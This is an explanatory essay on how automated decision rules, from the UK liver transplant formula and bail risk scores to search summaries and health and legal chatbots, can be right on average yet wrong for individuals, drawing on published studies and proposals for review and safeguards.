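# Automated decisions in law and medicine: how they misjudge individuals and how to review them

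## How a rule that is right on average can be wrong for one person

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to guide the officials, doctors and judges who make them. Most of these systems apply a general rule to one person at a time. People may write the rule, or software may derive it from records of past cases. Builders and buyers judge the systems by their results over thousands of people, but a rule with a good overall record can still produce a bad result for one person.

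Sarah Meredith was 31, had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis, and needed a new liver. The United Kingdom uses a formula to rank most adults waiting for one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell her story in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, drawing on a Financial Times investigation from November 2023. She found out by accident that the formula existed. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she would not understand. No doctor could override her score, and she had no way to appeal it. She finally saw how heavily her age counted against her by using a web app built by a surgeon's research team.

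The formula belongs to a national scheme that began in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs it, states in *National Liver Offering Scheme* that the scheme aims to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. For each candidate, a computer uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient to predict survival with the liver and without it, then subtracts the second from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer. But the formula counts only five years of survival, because the developers did not have longer follow-up data readily available.

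A hypothetical 31-year-old who would live three years without a transplant and forty with one gains 37 years, but the five-year cap counts at most two of them. A hypothetical 62-year-old who would live six months without a transplant and twelve years with one gains eleven and a half years, of which up to four and a half count, so the older patient ranks higher. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival after a transplant is much the same for nearly everybody, and as Narayanan and colleagues point out, the ranking mostly reflects how soon each patient would die without one. According to NHS figures reported by the BBC and repeated in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

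Even on a cautious reading of the evidence, patients as a whole have done about as well under the scheme as under the old system, or better. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not get worse. The gain looks less secure over a longer period. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or grew too ill for surgery within a year of listing ranges from 6% to 12% depending on the year, against 10% to 11% before the scheme. Sharing also changed from regional to national when the new score was introduced, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

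Nobody can know whether Meredith would have received a particular liver with a different score. But the rule, working as designed, did not count most of the years that a patient her age might hope to gain. A *poorly fitted decision* follows a general rule correctly but is wrong for a particular person because the rule misses something about their case.

### From past cases to a decision

Developers build a predictive model from records of patients, claimants or defendants whose outcomes are known. They choose the facts the model may use (its inputs) and the outcome it predicts (its target). Software then adjusts the weight on each input until the predictions are as close as possible, on average, to what happened. The finished model takes a new person's inputs and returns a *score*, usually an estimated probability of the outcome.

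A *threshold* turns the score into an action. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) use the example of women with a suspicious ovarian tumour. A common threshold is a 10% risk of cancer, and surgery is recommended at or above it but not below. The liver scheme has no fixed threshold, so a patient has to score higher than the next patient on the list.

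A *false positive* is a person wrongly flagged, here a woman with a harmless tumour who is sent to surgery because of her score. A *false negative* is a person wrongly passed over, here a woman with cancer whose score falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite. Nine in ten women who score exactly 10% have no cancer, and doctors who set the threshold there have accepted those false positives in order to miss fewer cancers.

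*Calibration* means that, among people given a score of 20%, for example, about 20% have the outcome. It is useful, but it describes groups. In the hospital data that Barreñada and colleagues used, 37% of the tumours were malignant. A model that gave every one of those women a score of 37% would be perfectly calibrated on that data, but none of them would learn anything about her own tumour from it. Cen and Raghavan make the general point in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) that good average performance does not guarantee a good result for a given individual. The quantity that software minimises is usually an average, and so is the accuracy figure that developers report.

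### Four sources of poor fit

The simplest way a rule can misjudge someone is by leaving out a relevant fact. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one person who waited over three years for a liver recalls being too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. Quality of life is not among the liver offering scheme's 28 inputs, so two patients with the same 28 values get the same score even if their quality of life differs. The organisations want it added, but concede that it is hard to measure comparably across liver diseases.

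A person may also be unlike the people in the data. A condition that appears once in a training set barely affects the average, so a model can do badly on it and still look accurate overall. Sometimes the whole population differs. Cen and Raghavan, for example, would not expect a model trained on American criminal cases to perform well in Britain. The liver scheme had a related problem. Its developers built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using different sources of data. When the models were combined, changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant. A 2023 letter in The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reports that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant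 revised the estimates in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the records were younger or healthier in other ways. A reader commenting on their essay cites a defence by Raj and colleagues, who argue that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and fare poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify a lower priority for some of them, but it does not explain why a cancer diagnosis alone should raise a patient's predicted survival.

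A rule can also misjudge people because of its *proxy target*, the measurable outcome a model is trained to predict in place of what the decision is really about. The scheme used survival over five years as a proxy for years of life gained, and a patient group had objected to this in 2015, before the scheme began. In an older and less obvious medical case, a model for pneumonia predicted a lower risk of complications for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent people with asthma to intensive care, where they got better treatment and did well. The model had therefore learned their risk given that treatment, but the decision was about who needed it. Researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model. If a hospital had used it, patients with asthma would have been the first to lose the intensive care that was protecting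 them.

The last source is uncertainty that no available data can remove. Barreñada and colleagues point out that two patients who match on every predictor in the best possible model can still have different outcomes, and that this does not make the prediction invalid. Similarly, two defendants can have identical files, yet only one will commit an offence if released. Narayanan and colleagues describe pretrial prediction as barely more accurate than a coin flip but think health outcomes are much more predictable, though this varies by disease. Other uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is best. Larger samples and better measurement can reduce some of this uncertainty, but not all of it, and several models that are about equally accurate may give the same person different predictions, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*.

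### One patient, several risks

A model bases one person's probability on a group of people it treats as similar. This group is called the *reference class*, and somebody has to choose it.

A woman of 45 has a small ovarian tumour. Judged against everyone in the hospital data above, all of whom had surgery, her risk of cancer is 37%. The other counts in this example are invented. Of 400 earlier patients of about her age with a tumour of about that size, 24 had cancer, which puts her risk at 6%, below the threshold. Fifty of those 400 also had a raised level of CA125, a protein in the blood, as she does, and 9 of the 50 had cancer. That puts her risk at 18%, and the recommendation is surgery. Only the comparison group has changed, and each figure is correct for its group, so calibration cannot settle which one is hers. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that truly individual risks do not exist,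 because a person belongs to an infinite number of subgroups.

A narrower group often helps, as the blood test does here, but the narrowest group isn't necessarily the best one. The 9 cases in 50 could easily have been 6 or 12 by luck, which would put her risk anywhere from 12% to 24%. A few more details would shrink the group to the woman herself, who has no past frequency. In the real data, the CA125 value was missing for 31% of patients, so whether a woman like this one counts as a 6% case or an 18% case may depend on whether anybody ordered the test.

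### When the thing sought is rare

A test that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the base rate, the proportion of people who have the outcome, is low. Suppose an agency checks 10,000 people who receive a benefit, 1% of whom are ineligible, with a test that is right 95% of the time for both eligible and ineligible people. The test would flag 95 of the 100 ineligible people and 495 of the 9,900 eligible people, so about 84% of the people it flagged would be eligible.

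| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Eligible | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The test flags 590 of the 10,000 people and is wrong about 495 of them, or about 84%. It is still right for 9,500 people overall, which is the stated 95% accuracy, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right for 9,900. A flagged claimant is about 16% likely to be ineligible, not 95% likely, as an official who hears "95% accurate" might assume.

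Let *p* be the share of claimants who are ineligible, *s* the share of ineligible claimants the test flags, and *f* the share of eligible claimants it flags. The proportion of flags that are wrong is then *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]. With the same test, this proportion drops to 32% if 10% of claimants are ineligible and to 5% if half are. A stricter threshold can still leave most flags wrong. If it flagged only 1% of eligible claimants and still caught 80% of ineligible ones, then among 9,900 eligible and 100 ineligible claimants the agency would flag 99 people wrongly and 80 rightly, and would miss 20.

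### Poor fit, group bias and data error

Meredith's complaint differs from that of a patient whose blood result a clerk has typed in wrongly. The rule may suit that patient, and correcting the record would correct the decision. Software faults can be fixed in a similar way. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later. Checking the records and software does not catch a decision that fits the person poorly, because every entry is accurate and the program runs as intended. Cen and Raghavan therefore distinguish their proposed right to be an exception from a right to rectification. A person who invokes the right to be an exception does not have to prove that the rule produced an error.

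Group bias means that errors or burdens fall more heavily on one group than on others. A system without group bias can still misjudge individuals. An agency could spread its 495 mistaken flags evenly across age, sex and ethnic groups and pass a bias audit, but it would still have accused 495 eligible people.

Still, the categories overlap. The five-year cap misjudged Meredith because of her age, so her case involves both poor fit and group bias. Figures for other young patients revealed a problem that one patient could hardly have proved from her own file. Someone with a very rare condition has no comparable group whose figures could do the same. Missing data is a borderline case of data error. When a CA125 value was missing, Barreñada and colleagues estimated it from the patient's other measurements. This is sound practice on average, but it assigns an ordinary value to a woman whose real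 value may have been what made her unusual.

### What raises the stakes

How much care to take with a person the rule may not fit depends first on how severe the harm would be. A bad film suggestion only wastes an evening. Cen and Raghavan think the duty of care should grow with the risk of harm. Where that risk is high, they would have the decision-maker presume that the person is an exception and inflict the harm only when sufficiently confident that she is not. It also matters whether the harm can be reversed. In Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), the legal precedent they use, the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a penalty so serious and irrevocable required a look at the "character and record of the individual offender". An agency can repay a benefit it stopped by mistake, but the person may already have been evicted by the time the money arrives.

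The presumption works best where the decision-maker can hold back, as a judge in doubt can by releasing a defendant. It works less well for liver transplants, because a liver has to go to somebody quickly and each exception made for one patient moves another down the list. Narayanan and colleagues therefore accept that some principled ranking is needed here, but they object to this one.

It also matters whether the person can refuse the decision or correct it. A woman with an ovarian tumour can discuss the score with her doctor and choose. A liver patient can decline an organ but not the ranking. A job applicant could in principle try elsewhere, but when many employers screen with the same model, they all misjudge him in the same way. Liver patients in the United States are in a different position from Meredith when a score needs correcting. UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver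 Review Board* describes a board to which a transplant hospital can apply when the calculated score does not reflect how urgently a patient needs a liver, and the hospital can appeal if the board refuses. British doctors have had some discretion outside the score, since hospitals choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 calls that discretion a lifeline for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. The charity was responding to a draft official review of the scheme, which recommended an appeals process, measures of quality of life and an end to the unadjusted use of age. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

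## Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots

Like the liver formula, search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots apply general patterns to one person at a time. They usually have far fewer facts about the person, sometimes only the few words she has typed. When a search engine gives a patient an answer at home, nobody approves it beforehand and no board hears appeals against it.

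### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

A recommendation system suggests films, songs or products that a user has not tried. One common method, collaborative filtering, finds other users whose past ratings resemble hers and predicts that she will like what they liked. It requires no information about the items themselves. In the invented table below, four people have rated a new thriller from 1 to 5, and the system has to predict what Ruth and Tom would give it.

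| | Heist film | Space film | Romance | Silent film | New thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | ? |
| Tom | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | ? |

Adding up the gaps between two people's ratings of the four older films roughly measures how far apart their tastes are. Ruth is 2 points from Anna and 2 from Ben, but 10 from David and 13 from Carla. A system that averages the ratings of the two nearest users predicts 4.5 for her. This is a sensible guess because Anna and Ben rated the older films much as she did.

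Tom likes heist films and silent films and dislikes the other two. His nearest users are Anna, who is 6 points away, and Carla, who is 9 points away. Anna gave the thriller 5 and Carla gave it 1, so the system predicts the average, 3. Neither woman thought the film was middling, and neither shares Tom's tastes. More users would help him only if some shared his combination of likes and dislikes.

Larger systems use more complex calculations but have the same difficulty. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) reviews earlier research showing that music listeners with tastes outside the mainstream are likely to get the worst recommendations. Building a separate model for them may reduce accuracy because that model cannot learn from other users' ratings. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) tests a different remedy. It identifies niche users by how poor their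 recommendations are, which worked better than explicitly measuring how mainstream the users were. Training then gives more weight to errors about those users, which made the quality of recommendations more even in the tests. However, changing the weights does not add the similar users that Tom lacks.

Tom will notice within ten minutes that the thriller does not suit him, but someone who reads the wrong range for a blood test may never discover the mistake.

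### One query from many different people

People with different needs type the same words into a search engine. An engine that learns from earlier searchers' clicks will put the page that suited most of them first. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who look up the dose of a common painkiller are healthy adults, and the other five are pregnant or have kidney disease. If the engine puts the standard adult dose at the top, it serves the 95 well, and average satisfaction looks excellent. The page the other five need may well be further down, but to bring it up they would have to add the right word to the query, which means already knowing that they are exceptions.

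A list of links gives these five people some protection, because they can see several pages and notice contradictions between them. A single written answer at the top of the screen removes much of that protection.

Google's AI Overviews are answers of this kind, and in January 2026 The Guardian reported that health experts had found several of them misleading. According to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, a search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Typical results differ between these groups, so a patient whose result is normal only for a different group could assume she is well and skip a follow-up appointment.

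Some of the other examples were plain errors, which a correction would fix for every reader. One summary listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, although it screens for cervical cancer.

Google disputed the findings. It called many of the examples "incomplete screenshots" and said the vast majority of its summaries were factual and helpful, according to Search Engine Journal's account of the *Guardian* investigation. It told Tom's Guide that its own clinicians had found much of the information accurate and supported by reputable websites. One disputed summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this completely incorrect and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Google replied that the right diet depends on the patient's situation and that the summary went into more detail. But if the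 right diet varies by patient, a summary shown to everyone who types the query needs to make that very clear.

Gizmodo confirmed a few days later that two searches about liver test ranges no longer produced a summary. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions could still produce one. Blocking particular phrases is a weak remedy because people can ask the same question in many ways. The investigation does not show how common such answers are, since the reporters chose the queries. They also got different summaries when they repeated a search, so a single screenshot, good or bad, is weak evidence of how reliable the summaries are.

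### Chatbots that advise patients

A chatbot could give better advice than a search summary because it can ask about the person it is advising. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns in large amounts of existing writing. Their accuracy varies widely between models. On everyday health questions, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) reports an accuracy of 84.62% for ChatGPT-4o and 50.00% for the much smaller Llama3-8b. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test of five popular chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". These figures do not distinguish answers that are wrong for everyone from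 answers that are wrong only for the person asking.

They also leave out what happens when a member of the public asks the questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

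Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

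Much of the loss came from information that people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

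The participants were acting out a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. All three models are now old. Most tests of newer products have used written cases, with no members of the public taking part.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each, for a total of 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* the patient, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It advised an appointment within a day or two instead of the emergency department.

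The 52% figure covers only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the service never rated a case as less urgent than it was. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. The pattern still matters for unusual patients, because the service recognised emergencies that fitted the standard description but often missed those where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In the asthma case, its response mentioned a warning sign in the blood results but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The test also required the service to choose one of four levels of urgency, whereas in ordinary use it might have given a less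 definite answer.

Newer models do not reliably miss fewer emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) compares older and newer versions from four companies. The share of emergencies recognised rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, did not change for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy rose by 25 points at the same time, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have missed the decline. Some of these chatbots may already have caught most emergencies, leaving little room for gains. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases. None of these tests repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison between a model working alone and a person using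 it.

### Chatbots that advise on the law

Legal answers depend even more clearly on facts that the question may omit. In an ordinary US federal civil case, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives the losing side 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days if the federal government is a party. Someone who lost a case against a federal agency 40 days ago and reads only about the 30-day limit may give up an appeal she could still bring. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses the same rule to show that checking for invented citations is not enough, because a genuine citation may be to a provision that does not govern her case.

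For an immigrant, the missing facts can include an expired visa, an old arrest or an earlier deportation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested how often chatbots give legal advice, including about immigration. American law generally lets anyone explain the law, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to somebody's situation. The study turned each of 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal help into a three-turn conversation and ran the conversations through 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice as the courts define it. For immigration the figure was 52%.

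Those percentages measure how often chatbots give advice, not how often the advice is wrong. They are also approximate, because a language model labelled the responses, and the two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than with the model. The rise over time is clearer. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between those releases, their maker, Anthropic, dropped a written principle that steered its models away from specific legal advice and towards suggesting a lawyer. The two models also differ in other ways, so this change may not explain the whole gap.

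Escher and colleagues had four lawyers read ten conversations each to assess the quality of the advice. The lawyers' main complaint was that chatbots did not collect the facts a competent adviser would need. After a car accident, some did not ask about neurological injuries, which clients often fail to mention because they are thinking about broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale, chatbots suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy but did not ask questions about whether delay would help them. In immigration cases, chatbots gave muddled accounts of the options, including steps that could bring a migrant to the attention of officials trying to deport her. Forty conversations are a small sample, and without a comparison group they cannot show whether people would be better off with no help at all.

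### What the designer can do

Designers cannot rely on complaints to reveal bad answers. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. Any safeguard therefore has to work before the user acts on the advice.

One safeguard is to ask for missing facts, which can make the advice much better, though not for everyone. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history, the other with test results, vital signs and examination findings as well. The extra information raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, the proportion it sent to a doctor fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. But it underestimated the urgency of 56.2% of emergencies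 with the extra information, compared with 46.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people at home also have no laboratory results to enter.

Chatbots often fail to ask even for information the user has. Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only that she feels dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice, a long list of emergency signs and some possible causes, and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might not read them. The researchers tested 11 models at 269 points in reconstructed conversations. When the model should have asked for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even when the prompt included an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. An instruction to be action-oriented may discourage questions, so a prompt that listed what to ask might work better. The exact percentage is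 less reliable because GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified the responses.

Designers can also avoid relying on the language model to choose the questions. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares triage done entirely by GPT-5.2 with a hybrid system in which rules structure the questions, a statistical model estimates urgency and a language model writes the text. The rules can guarantee that certain questions are always asked. However, language models simulated the patients in that comparison. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing real patients with simulated ones, and found that the simulated patients got better results and only weakly predicted how real patients would do.

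Asking users about their circumstances can create legal risks. One chatbot asked an immigrant about overstayed visas, arrests and past removals, and the lawyer reviewing the conversation objected that no professional confidentiality protected the answers. A chatbot that asks for facts and applies the law to them is also doing work that courts reserve for lawyers. A chatbot that gives only general information stays within the rules, but the user must work out whether the general rule applies to her. To stay within the law, a designer can have the chatbot ask only for facts that change which information is relevant, such as the state and the date of a decision, and refer the user to a lawyer for questions that depend on her immigration history.

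If the facts are not available, the answer can state whom it applies to. A liver test range could come with the age group and sex it describes, and an appeal deadline with the court and the type of opponent. To check such statements, *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) has reviewers read an answer to a question such as whether abortion is legal, and mark every American state for which that answer is correct. An answer fails if it is correct in only some states and doesn't say so. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* proposes changing the jurisdiction or the date in the question to see whether the answer changes as it should.

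These checks show whether the text states the limits, but not whether readers act on them. Bean and colleagues' results are discouraging on that point, since many participants ignored a correct suggestion on their screen. Readers are probably more likely to act on a limit if it comes first and is in terms they can check against themselves, such as "for women over 60". Stating a location does not guarantee careful advice either. In the legal audit, 21 of 23 models gave more legal advice when the user named a state, by a median of 4.4 percentage points, but that figure does not show whether the advice suited the state any better.

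The remaining safeguard is to refer urgent or complicated cases to a professional. Escher and colleagues found that 81.0% of responses referred the user to a lawyer or other outside help, but only 61.5% firmly recommended it. The referral rate fell between the first and second turns for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points, although by then the user has usually disclosed more that a lawyer ought to hear. A program outside the language model could repeat the referral whenever certain facts appear, such as a deportation order or a court date.

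Such a trigger has to work consistently. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in a mental health crisis to a helpline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a patient with suicidal thoughts and included only the symptoms, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger, it appeared in none. Consistency alone is not enough, however. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) adjusted a model's settings so that it gave nearly the same output each time, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases and did so more predictably.

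A designer could instead have the chatbot send everybody to a professional, but ChatGPT Health already recommended unnecessary care in 83 of 128 responses to people who could have stayed at home. People who get that advice for every sore throat may stop following it, and those who do follow it take up appointments that sicker patients need. A narrower rule has better support. The chatbot would refer people with well-known danger signs, which models can recognise, and would refer more readily when a known illness is getting worse. Little research has measured whether people then go. Escher and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot's referral leads anyone to a lawyer, and their reviewers feared that the chatbot's confident draft would persuade people they did not need one.

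## Deciding whether a prediction may settle the case

A defendant jailed because of a risk score cannot ignore it the way a person can ignore a chatbot's advice. Whoever is responsible for such a decision must first choose what role a prediction will have. It can settle the outcome, as the liver formula does for most British patients, or inform a person who decides, as risk scores do in many American courts, or be left out. The choice depends partly on whether people predict better than formulas, which psychologists have studied for about a century, and partly on whether better prediction is enough to justify a decision about one person.

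### The record of statistical rules

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried in the 1920s to predict which Illinois prisoners would break the law again on parole. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and past employment, and gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

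Burgess also compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess's points (ten or more means success) | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

The margins are small, and each psychiatrist did about as well as the points in one column. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas Burgess made a prediction for every man.

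The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this study and a dozen others in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical judgement" to mean whatever informal process goes on in an expert's head, and "statistical prediction" to mean a formula based on past frequencies. He concluded that when the expert and the formula have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, the formula is never less accurate.

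Later reviews mostly support him. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared the two methods on 136 predictions. Formulas were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the expert. The many near-ties are still a reason to use the formula, because it is usually cheaper and gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

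Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. Somebody also has to observe and record a patient's behaviour before a formula can use it.

### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from the way researchers score predictions. Suppose a share *q* of the people with identical files will have the outcome, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counting the outcome as 1 and its absence as 0. Averaged over the group, it is

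*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term does not depend on the forecaster. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best prediction is the group's rate, which a statistical formula is meant to estimate.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 30 of them will miss their court date. A formula that gives each of them a 30% risk has an average squared error of 0.21. A judge who also looks at their demeanour gives half of them a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. If demeanour is irrelevant and 30% of each half miss court, her error is 0.25, worse than the formula's. If demeanour does matter, and 5 of the first 50 miss court compared with 25 of the second 50, her error is 0.17, better than the formula's. An expert can therefore beat a well-made formula only by using information it lacks.

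Real formulas can be inaccurate because they estimate *q* from past cases, and the rate may change. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within a few years. He also objects to judging predictions by averages, because a method designed to do well on averages is then bound to win, while a patient or defendant cares more about her own result.

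### The bail study, and how much judges and doctors vary

The best-known modern argument for statistical rules concerns bail. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and they try to predict whether he would miss court or commit a crime if released. Comparing their predictions with an algorithm's is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done.

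Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in 2018. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behavior of the extra people whom lenient judges release gives some indication of how people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In one simulation, releasing defendants in order of their predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did racial disparities.

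These numbers depend on several assumptions. The assignment of cases to judges must be close enough to random, and the defendants whom strict judges jail must resemble those with similar records whom lenient judges release. The predicted outcome must also cover what judges ought to care about. A judge who worries mainly about violence might look inaccurate on a measure that counts all crime equally. The researchers tested for several such problems. However, the simulation replaced the judges' decisions with the algorithm's ranking. Real judges who receive a score often depart from it, so a court that uses the score only as advice should expect a smaller gain.

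The same research suggests that the human alternative is not always dependable and varies with who decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who released the same share of defendants had considerably different rates of misconduct among the people they released. Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. In that study, most of the doctors' departures from the treatment guidelines were not justified by any measurable difference in how patients respond, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

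### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan can accept all of this evidence and still object, because a good average record does not show that a rule fits a particular person. Their proposed right to be an exception depends on the harm a decision could do, how far the rule is individualised, and how uncertain its prediction remains.

The harm a decision could do sets the standard that individualisation and uncertainty must meet. Individualisation means considering more of the person's relevant circumstances. A judge who learns during a hearing that a defendant has children to support can consider it at once, but most models have fixed inputs and cannot use a fact that was absent from their training data. Even with more inputs, some uncertainty remains. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction that she will commit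 murder. Even if the officials used every fact available that day, they would have no justification for confining her.

It is also not enough for the prediction to turn out right. A court that sentenced people by flipping a coin would sometimes choose correctly but would still wrong every defendant, because a coin flip is no basis for so serious a decision. This matters in practice because a defendant held in jail cannot prove that he would have come to court if released.

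Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for challenging decisions, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person challenging the decision would first show that the decision-maker had failed to assess the harm, justify the level of individualisation or properly account for uncertainty. The decision-maker could answer that a different decision would have required significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person could then propose a better procedure that avoided those problems.

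Cen and Raghavan do not say how to measure harm or how certain a judge must be before jailing someone, so two courts could recognise the same right and apply very different standards. Their argument also seems to apply to a judge's hunch as much as to a score. They reply that software can repeat one mistake in many places, as when employers share a hiring model, while people tend to make different mistakes.

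### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. If this is right, making a model more accurate would not make its decisions individually just, since every model generalises. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms in courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from facts about populations.

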